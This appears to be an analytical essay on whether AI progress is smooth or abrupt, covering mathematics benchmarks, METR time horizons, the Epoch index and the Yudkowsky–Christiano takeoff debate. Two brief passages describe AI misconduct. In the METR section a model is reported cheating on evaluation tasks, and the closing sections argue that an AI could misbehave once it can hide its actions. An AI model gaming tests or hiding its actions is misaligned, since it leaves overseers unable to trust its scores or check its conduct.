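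The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was proved in November 2026, when world economic growth was far below Christiano's threshold of 7% a year. A mathematician had worked on the proof with an AI for months. If it counts as a machine proof, the result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.2 to 2, based on the probabilities that he and Christiano gave in 2021. Multiplying this by the factor of 2 from the Olympiad result would overstate the evidence, because faster progress in mathematics made both results more likely.

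### A missed forecast is not a jump

All these forecasts were too low, but that doesn't show that progress was discontinuous. A discontinuity is a departure from the earlier trend, and a forecaster may not have expected that trend to continue. Suppose a score has risen 10 points a year for five years and stands at 50. A forecaster expects a slowdown and predicts 53 for next year. If the score reaches 60, the forecast was 7 points too low even though the trend did not change.

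In the institute's tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. This gives some support to Christiano, who had praised extrapolation, although the comparison covered all 38 settled questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities outside AI. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, predicting that machines would remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as machines actually removed.

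MATH had hardly any earlier trend to break, because the benchmark was only months old when the contest began. The forecasters expected scores to rise from 7% to 52% in just under four years, or about 11 or 12 points a year. AI gained 43 points in less than one year, nearly four years of the progress they expected. That gap measures how far the result exceeded their forecasts, not whether progress sped up.

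The Olympiad had the same difficulty, as Christiano had pointed out, so neither question could show that a smooth trend had broken. But this is awkward for gradualists too. Extrapolation was their best tool, and they had almost no data to extrapolate from in two cases where forecasters most needed help.

### Olympiad and FrontierMath scores

Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six Olympiad problems in 2024, and the best systems solved five in 2025. Two data points are too few to show whether progress was smooth or abrupt.

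How abrupt the advance looks also depends on which systems count. AlphaProof was a specialized program that wrote formal proofs. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, the best general-purpose language models could solve only two of the six problems on the American national olympiad, a similar contest. The record for general-purpose models went from two problems to five within months. A third measure counts only open-source systems. In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026. People could have chosen any of the three measures beforehand, and progress looks much more abrupt on the general-purpose measure than on the one that includes AlphaProof.

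FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, is harder. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and one in Tier 4, the top tier, can take weeks. Every model scored under 2% when the benchmark came out in November 2024, according to Digital Applied (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a Tier 4 record of 13% in October 2025. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached about 88%.

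Measured in percentages, most of the rise came in the last eight months. Converting the scores to logits, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, does not remove the acceleration. The gain was about 2.0 logits in the first 11 months (counting the launch score as 2%) and 3.9 in the next eight, so the monthly rate more than doubled. However, the first score comes from the whole original benchmark and the other two from Tier 4, its hardest part. A model that scored 13% on Tier 4 would have scored higher on the easier problems, so the comparison understates the early progress.

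Epoch also revised the test partway through the series, on 12 June 2026, to deal with errors in 42% of the problems. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems and no model could get credit for them, GPT-5 Pro's 13% would have been about 22% of the sound problems. The correction might therefore explain 9 points of the rise, leaving 66.

On 12 September, the Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by AI, and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. This result concerns the share of problems that at least one AI has ever solved, rather than a single model's score. That share can only rise, and it can reach 100% before any single model does.

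People chose FrontierMath as a metric in advance. Epoch wrote the problems when models could solve almost none of them, so it did not pick the benchmark for a smooth result. But a gradualist who now fits an S-curve to the scores is choosing that shape after seeing them.

### Open problems as a measure

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart. On 1 August the company published ten results on problems open for at least a decade, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. On 6 October it announced 377 more. Later that month its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a belief about how long certain logic problems must take to solve.

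Someone could plot 1, 10 and 377 on a logarithmic scale and call the result rapid exponential growth. This would be a good example of what Yudkowsky complained about. Nobody had proposed this count as a metric beforehand, the three announcements used different standards for what to include, and OpenAI decided when to publish.

For some of these problems, mathematicians have older measures of progress that leave an analyst much less freedom. One concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem at the center of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For a problem with *n* variables, the best algorithms needed about *c*^*n* steps, and researchers had spent decades trying to lower *c*. The other two concern the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the "zeros" of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all have a real part of exactly ½ and so lie on a single line.

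| Measure | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *c* for the fastest known 3-SAT algorithm | 1.334 in 1999, 1.307 in 2011, almost no change after that | As close to 1 as anyone likes (October) |
| Share of zeros proved to lie on the line | One third in 1974, two fifths in 1989, five twelfths in 2020 | A small improvement (August), then all of them (November) |
| Upper limit on the real part of a zero | 1 since the nineteenth century | Some number below 1 (October), then ½ (November) |

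The first measure shows a discontinuity of roughly 300 years, three times AI Impacts' threshold for a large jump. From 1999 to 2026, *c* fell by about 0.001 a year, and at that rate it would have taken roughly 300 years to fall from 1.307 to 1. The second measure shows a similar discontinuity, since the share of zeros had been rising by less than a fifth of a percentage point a year. There had been no progress on the third measure to extrapolate from.

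However, these numbers measure what mathematicians know, not how capable AI is. Results in mathematics came in jumps long before AI, because even a nearly complete proof usually establishes nothing. A jump in *c* is therefore compatible with smooth progress in the systems that found the algorithm.

### Could anyone have seen the proofs coming?

A gradualist can point to the steps that led to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove it in August, but improved the bound on the share of zeros. In October, OpenAI's results included the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", the weaker statement that puts the limit somewhere below 1. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The proof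 was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The October result fits Christiano's picture especially well. He expected a slightly worse version of any important advance to come first and to have much of the same effect. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł says that "the vast majority of consequences" of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker statement. The proof also combined known ideas instead of introducing new concepts, as one would expect from systems that were steadily getting better at searching existing mathematics.

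But this precursor came only 45 days before the full proof, after more than 160 years in which nobody had proved either result. Progress can be gradual in Christiano's sense and still leave people only a month and a half to react.

A critic can point to what well-informed people wrote in August. Anthropic called proving the Riemann hypothesis "an unreasonable challenge" for Claude and said readers might have expected the failure. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof arrived 102 days after Anthropic's post. Claude Fable 5 had already scored about 88% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, but no one knew what score on problems with known answers would correspond to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The benchmark also could not have tracked the last steps, because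 AI had exhausted Tier 4 by mid-September.

The critic has the stronger case on prediction. Mathematicians could tell from steady gains on tests that AI was improving quickly, but not when it would solve a particular open problem, which was what they needed to know. The gradualist is right that weaker results came first, at least for the Riemann hypothesis, but people could recognize them as steps toward a proof only once the proof existed.

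The amount of human help complicates both readings. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's observation that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, while most of OpenAI's 377 results came from a single prompt. If the metric is what AI can do from one prompt, the Riemann proof does not belong on the graph, and the quasi-Riemann result may be the more impressive point. If the metric is what an expert can do with AI, an analyst would also need to know how many experts tried hard problems and failed, which no company reports.

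### People who were surprised

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel describes progress as yearly steps. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2024 they could barely solve any problems in a high-school contest, and in 2025 they won Olympiad gold. In 2026 they moved from minor Erdős problems to a Millennium Prize problem, which took 88 hours. A gradualist could cite the same list as evidence of regular progress. But Patel compiled the list afterward, and his entry for 2024 leaves out AlphaProof's four Olympiad problems, presumably because he had general-purpose models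 in mind. Including them would make the step to 2025 look much smaller.

Others who follow the field closely were also shocked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's summary of the autumn's proofs, which is one expletive repeated four times. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* suggests "shocks" as a better word than "achievements". These reactions are good evidence that people could not reliably predict the results, but weaker evidence of a jump, for the same reason that a missed forecast is.

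The philosopher Toby Ord offers a measure on which AI has barely advanced. Patel quotes his view that there is "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. Both claims can be true. A forecaster who had chosen "new fields founded by AI" as the metric in 2021 would now see almost no progress, but a sudden rise could be as hard to predict from that record as it was from the Olympiad record in 2021.

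Since August 2026 there has been a better way to test claims about open problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark of 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open that month. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, and Lean checks the answers. The list and the budget are public, so a gradualist can state in advance what share AI will solve by a given date and how large a step between two models would count as a jump.

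## Do time horizons and capability indexes escape the charge?

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index were the two measures people used most in 2025 and 2026 to argue that AI progress follows a trend. Both trend lines begin with models released before the measure existed, so the charge of post hoc choice applies to the early part of each line. But METR and Epoch AI kept scoring new models, and those later scores test whether the trends hold.

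### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) combined the existing task sets RE-Bench and HCAST with 66 shorter tasks and timed skilled people on them. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the time a task takes people. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience work as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It uses an estimate when it has no reliable human time. The contractors start with little background, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less.

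METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. These rates are averages, and the model's success can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

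Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Nobody was plotting time horizons in 2019, and METR assembled the task set years later, so Yudkowsky could fairly call this part of the line hindsight. METR did compare several curves, and for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejected a curve that levels off because it saw no sign of a slowdown and because small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

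### How the seven-month trend did afterwards

The last model on the original graph was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives its 50% horizon as about 55 minutes. GPT-6 Astra was in use by 12 September 2026, which is 565 days later. The original doubling time was 212 days, so the line should by then have reached

55 minutes × 2^(565/212) ≈ 5.8 hours

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, listed in the table as 40 hours. Most of the other measurements come from METR's data file, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

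| Model | Date | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 129 days | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.2 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.8 hours | 5.9 hours | 12.0 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 3.6 hours | 8.5 hours | 17.4 hours |
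| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 5.8 hours | 19 hours | about 40 hours |

All five models were above the original trend, and the gap widened. That trend would not have reached 40 hours until April 2028, so GPT-6 Astra was about 19 months ahead of it. Starting the trend from o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025, raises the prediction for September 2026 to 9.8 hours, still only a quarter of the measured value.

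Kwa and colleagues had already written in 2025 that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. That August, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. METR's later fit to models since 2023 gives 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

The predictions in the 129-day column are more accurate, but METR fitted that rate to a period that includes most of the models in the table. Only GPT-6 Astra is a new test of the rate, and its horizon was twice the prediction. METR's latest doubling time is about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

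These revisions change forecasts a lot. Horizons grow 3.3-fold a year if they double every 212 days, 7-fold at 129 days and 10-fold at 110. On the original trend, AI would reach a 50% horizon of one work month (167 hours) in mid-2029. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and growing at the newest rate, the horizon would reach that length in April 2027.

Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) wrongly give four months as the doubling time on the original chart. A reader of either article would think METR's first trend had held, but METR had replaced it with a faster one.

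### How much depends on the human times?

If the human completion time recorded for each task were twice the true time, every horizon would double and the trend line would move up without getting steeper. Errors affect the trend more if they grow or shrink with task length.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and uncertain completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those people would have finished sooner and made the long tasks look shorter than they are, so the true trend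 would be steeper than the measured one.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) identifies a different problem. The time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty for AI overall, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A small improvement in a model can therefore double its time horizon several times within that range. The leading models crossed it between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the speed-up after 2023 may come from the tasks. This cannot explain the later growth from 55 minutes to 40 hours, all of which was above that range.

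### Half the time or four times in five

An assistant that fails half the time is of limited use for work that nobody checks, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. In the logistic formula, the 80% horizon is *h* × 0.25^(1/β). If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or two doublings shorter. Toby Ord found the same gap in METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). At the rate of progress then, AI would need another 14 months to reach 80% success on tasks it could do half the time. The doubling times were 212 days at the 50% level and 213 at the 80% level, so the choice of level barely affected the slope.

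In early 2026, the choice did affect when progress seemed to happen:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

At the 50% success level, Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, released eight weeks earlier. At 80%, its horizon was four minutes longer. The early version of Mythos Preview made the larger advance at 80%, where its horizon was twice that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's horizon was about half of Opus 4.6's at 50%, but longer than Opus 4.6's at 80%.

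The fitted curve exaggerates these differences. METR (2026) explained in March that results on very easy tasks strongly affect the logistic fit and tend to flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Other reasonable fits lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be 7.8 hours and its 80% horizon 2.3 hours, a ratio of about three instead of ten.

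METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to be similar.

### Running out of long tasks

Ordinary benchmarks stop being informative once models score near 100%. Time horizons were supposed to last longer, but they also need tasks that the best models fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31. METR did not rerun the oldest models, so its long-run graph combined measurements from the old and new task sets. On that graph, the time horizon still doubled every 196 days, the same rate as with the old set, but METR warned that the trend is sensitive to the mix of tasks.

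A month later, METR (2026) wrote that it needed much longer tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and in May METR began to label measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The 95% interval for the early version of Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that intervals this wide cannot separate models that plainly differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They can also hide jumps, because an interval that spans a factor of two in each direction covers one doubling on either side. On the original trend of one doubling every seven months, a model seven months ahead of schedule could therefore appear to be on time.

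Some analysts exclude the unreliable measurements. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects when AI will reach time horizons of a work week and a work month, follows METR's rule and leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours. This removes noise, but also the models most likely to show another acceleration.

Time horizons also depend on how cheating is scored. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. According to Metavert, the model's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. A trend line that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and doubles every 129 days gives about 13 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's release in July. The scoring rule can therefore move the model from slightly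 below that trend to at least 20 times above it. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. This eases the shortage of long tasks, but the long end of the scale now depends more on estimates. If the estimates for week-long tasks were double the true times and those for one-hour tasks were right, GPT-6 Astra's true horizon would be 20 hours, and the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 127 days instead of 104. An error of that size could explain the whole difference between METR's earlier rate and the rate up to GPT-6 Astra, but not the difference from the original seven-month trend.

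### Do other tasks show the same trend?

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's time-horizon method to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A language model estimated how long each problem would take a person. A single exponential fits the results well from June 2023 to February 2026, without a second, faster trend. Whether growth in time horizons sped up therefore depends on the tasks used to measure them.

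METR's November update included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's time horizon gives little information about such work, since most of the tasks used to measure it have answers that a program can check.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At the 80% level, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. METR has always said that AI does worse on messy work than on its tidy tasks, so a constant gap would not count against the trend. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October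 2026. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a separate trend, but they are a reason not to assume that METR's doubling time applies to other kinds of work.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects mainly to people posting the graph as evidence that AI will soon replace many office workers. That claim goes well beyond software tasks with clear instructions.

### How the Epoch index replaces worn-out benchmarks

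The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the statistical method of Ho and colleagues, which estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. An invented example shows how this lets new benchmarks take over from old ones. An easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and scores on both follow the same S-curve:

| Model's capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
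|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

The hard benchmark separates the last two models, but the easy one barely does. Epoch can use the scores of models tested on both to determine how much harder one benchmark is than the other, so it can add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale. By late 2026 the index combined more than fifty benchmarks, according to Globaia.

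As with logits, the assumed S-curve turns uneven gains in percentages into even steps. If the first three models came out a year apart, scores on the easy benchmark rose by 38 percentage points in the first year and 10 in the second, while scores on the hard one rose by 10 and then 38. The index counts each year as a gain of 10 points. Adding the two benchmark scores also gives equal steps, of 48 percentage points each, so a wide range of benchmarks makes the choice of curve less important. This no longer holds where few benchmarks have the right difficulty, which is most likely for the newest and strongest models.

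Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale measures true capability, because a small step on a benchmark could be a large gain in what AI can do, or the reverse. This is a fair objection to treating equal steps on the ECI as equal gains in usefulness or danger. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But a forecast of the index itself can still be right or wrong.

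### The faster line from 2024

Epoch AI introduced the index in 2025, so it calculated all earlier scores retrospectively. It soon found that a single straight line did not fit them. Epoch first reported an acceleration from about 8 index points a year to about 15, which Ho and colleagues dated to April 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then tested the idea more carefully, using the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, predicted the later scores, added one more observation and repeated the process. They decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months. They also ran the test on daily values between releases, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

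On every measure but WeirdML, the best fit was a pair of straight lines (on a logarithmic scale for time horizons), one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so the shape of the acceleration is uncertain.

This is a better procedure than drawing a second line by eye, and Epoch had a reason for the division besides its fit. Reasoning models use more computing power when answering and are trained with more reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answers. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where such checks are possible. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which Epoch suggests may be why it shows no break. Epoch also notes that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from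 before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break.

But the test relied on hindsight, which no procedure could remove. Epoch included the split between reasoning and other models because it had already seen reasoning models do well. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have had that curve on the list.

### The forecast that Claude Fable 5.2 tested

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the two trend lines. Reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while other models had gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Epoch extended the faster line to the end of 2026 and gave a 90% range for the next record at each date. This was a proper prediction because it specified the metric, curve, date and margin of error in advance.

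Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with a score of 174. The trend line for that day was at 167.9, with a 90% range of about 164.3 to 173.9. The score was therefore at the upper edge of the range and about 6 points above the line, which is five months of progress at 14 points a year. About one result in 20 should fall above a well-calibrated 90% range, so a single score at the edge is a reason to doubt the trend but doesn't refute it.

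The jump is smaller when measured from the previous record, because that record was already above the trend line. GPT-6 Astra had set it about two months earlier with a score of 169. Fable 5.2 scored five points higher. A gain of that size would normally take a little over four months, so Fable 5.2 was about two months early. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 about a week later, which makes it less likely that the high score was peculiar to one company's model.

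Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in, which adds some uncertainty. In June, ProPakistani reported 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September the figures were 162.5 and 161.7. Changes of one or two points could move Fable 5.2 into or out of the forecast range, but would not bring it down to the line.

### Is a trend with a break still continuous?

How far ahead of the trend Fable 5.2 is depends on which line serves as the baseline. If we extend the slower line, for non-reasoning models, it reaches about 146 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scores 28 points above that, which puts it more than four years ahead of the slower line but five months ahead of the faster one.

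Most of those four years come from the change in slope. When the first reasoning models appeared, the faster line was only 4.7 points above the slower one, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. Since then, each calendar year has added a little over a year to the lead. A gradualist can fairly say that AI's capability never jumped far in a single step, and Greenblatt said much the same of progress in 2025. But anyone who used the old line to plan for 2026 would have been badly wrong, and nothing in the line indicated when it would steepen.

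A break added later is reasonable as a description if it has an independent cause and helps predict scores the analyst has not yet used, but it cannot count as a successful forecast by the original trend. If gradualists may add another break whenever a line fails, no series of scores could count against them. Yudkowsky complained about this freedom in 2021.

Another break may already have occurred. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main result that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found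 most informative.

The public scores allow a rough check, but the result depends on where the two lines meet. If they meet at the score of GPT-5 Pro, the record-holder in October 2025, the slope is 12.8 points a year before that point and 21.7 after, a 1.7-fold acceleration. But GPT-5 Pro scored 2 points below Epoch's trend. If the lines meet at the trend's value for that day, the slopes are about 14 and 20, a 1.4-fold acceleration. Both accelerations fall within METR's range.

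A trend can also break soon after a careful forecast. One research team measured the length of tasks, in the time they take humans, that models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the team's median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Its next report, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The tasks were almost too easy for the model to allow a precise estimate, but even the lowest estimate was above the forecast for 2028. The trend failed even though the team had named its metric and curve in advance and so could not be accused of choosing them in hindsight.

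The next extrapolation depends on which kind of curve people choose. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the latest acceleration compounds, a naive extension implies superintelligence within a year. On the ECI, Epoch's September line would reach about 184 at the start of 2028, while a line that rises 20 points a year from Fable 5.2 would reach about 197. That gap is wide enough to distinguish the two lines using models' scores, if the benchmarks are still hard enough to measure models at that level.

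## Can smooth measured progress bring an abrupt change in strategic power?

If a forecaster names a metric in advance and it then rises exactly as predicted, Yudkowsky's complaints about hindsight no longer apply, but his complaint about relevance still does. People mostly want to know about strategically relevant capabilities, meaning abilities that change what people or groups can do to one another, such as breaking into computers or automating AI research. A small, fully expected rise in a metric can bring a sudden change in one of these capabilities if the process has a critical point, if a slight lead decides a contest, or if the work is worth little until all of it is done.

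### Critical points

Yudkowsky's example of a critical point was the nuclear pile. Raising the pile's multiplication factor *k* from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations. He used this example against Christiano's argument that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. For AI, *k* would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement lets the system make on its own.

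How sudden this is depends on how long a generation lasts. 10,000 generations take less than three hours if each lasts a second, but more than 800 years if each is a month of AI research, in which case a *k* of 1.001 would have little practical importance. With monthly generations, growing 22,000-fold in about two years would require a *k* of 1.5. Passing the critical point therefore brings a sudden takeoff only if *k* quickly climbs well above 1 or the AI's research cycle is very short.

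People can sometimes predict a critical point before they reach it. Below the critical point, one neutron and all its descendants add up to 1 / (1 − *k*) neutrons, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The total grows without limit as *k* approaches 1, but its reciprocal, 1 − *k*, falls steadily to zero. The physicists who built the first pile, in Chicago in 1942, took measurements as they added layers, plotted a quantity of this kind, and knew beforehand roughly which layer would make the pile critical. They knew what to plot because they had a theory of chain reactions, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory of self-improvement.

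### Contests

The outcome of a contest depends on the difference in strength between the two sides, and a long contest magnifies the effect of small differences. A chess or Go player rated 100 Elo points below an opponent should win about 36% of their games, ignoring draws, but has only about a 0.2% chance of winning the majority of a 101-game match. If that player gains 200 points while the opponent's rating stays the same, their chance of winning a single game rises to 64%, and their chance of winning the match rises to 99.8%. Go programs used to gain about 200 points a year, so a year of ordinary progress would be enough to produce this reversal.

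If the opponent also gains 200 points, the expected result stays the same. A forecast about a contest therefore needs a trend line for each side, and small errors in either can change the predicted winner.

Christiano's essay used competition to argue against a sudden takeoff. He argued that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could "merely radically transform the world". The earlier developer would gain a large military advantage and could use it against the later one. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano was assuming his conclusion, because the argument works only if the earlier AI has most of the later one's power. Yudkowsky expected the decisive AI to be the first to improve itself far beyond its predecessors.

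### Work that pays only when it is complete

An earlier section showed how a long task can go from almost certain failure to likely success as each step becomes a little more reliable. Yudkowsky thought much of the economy worked this way. He said that a car that handles 99% of road situations has almost no economic value, and that someone with 95% of the technology needed to build a self-replicating organism would not get even 10% of the impact of having all of it. Speeding up one step also does little if another is the bottleneck. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly matters when approval takes months.

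Automating research could have a similarly abrupt effect. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast, the same formula as for the neutrons. Raising *f* from 50% to 51% makes research about 2% faster, but raising it from 98% to 99% doubles its speed. At 100%, people no longer limit it.

Christiano expected the last step to be less dramatic. He argued that by the time developers remove people from a process entirely, those people will be improving its output only modestly and won't be a sharp bottleneck. A laboratory can hand the last 1% of the work to an AI that does it somewhat worse than a person, as soon as the gain in speed outweighs the loss in quality. Yudkowsky thought this poorly described how horses were replaced in transport or how humans stopped mattering at the top of Go.

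He added that incentives can also change abruptly, since an AI that has reason to behave when it can hide 95% of what it does has reason to misbehave once it can hide everything.

### Christiano's reply

When a commenter compared AI to water, which warms steadily and then boils, Christiano replied that the models he used had transitions of that kind, but he disagreed about speed. He argued that AI systems get gradually better at any task, and that one can measure how long each system takes to do it. Improving AI without human help is also a task, so an AI that could transform itself within two hours would follow earlier systems that could do nearly the same thing in weeks, months or years.

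The commenter's model shows what happens when AI takes over from people. Let *q* be the quality of AI, *h* the rate at which people improve it, and *r* a constant for how well it improves itself:

rate of improvement = *h* + *rq*

While *rq* is small, quality rises almost linearly, but later *rq* dominates and growth becomes nearly exponential. AI's contribution overtakes people's when *rq* equals *h*, and total progress is then twice as fast as people could manage alone. Christiano had a more elaborate model in mind, in which growth speeds up further after the crossover, but he also expected progress to be "maybe 2x faster" once AI did most of the work.

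He asked why an AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than when it took about a year, as they did. He compared this to human culture, which he thought overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

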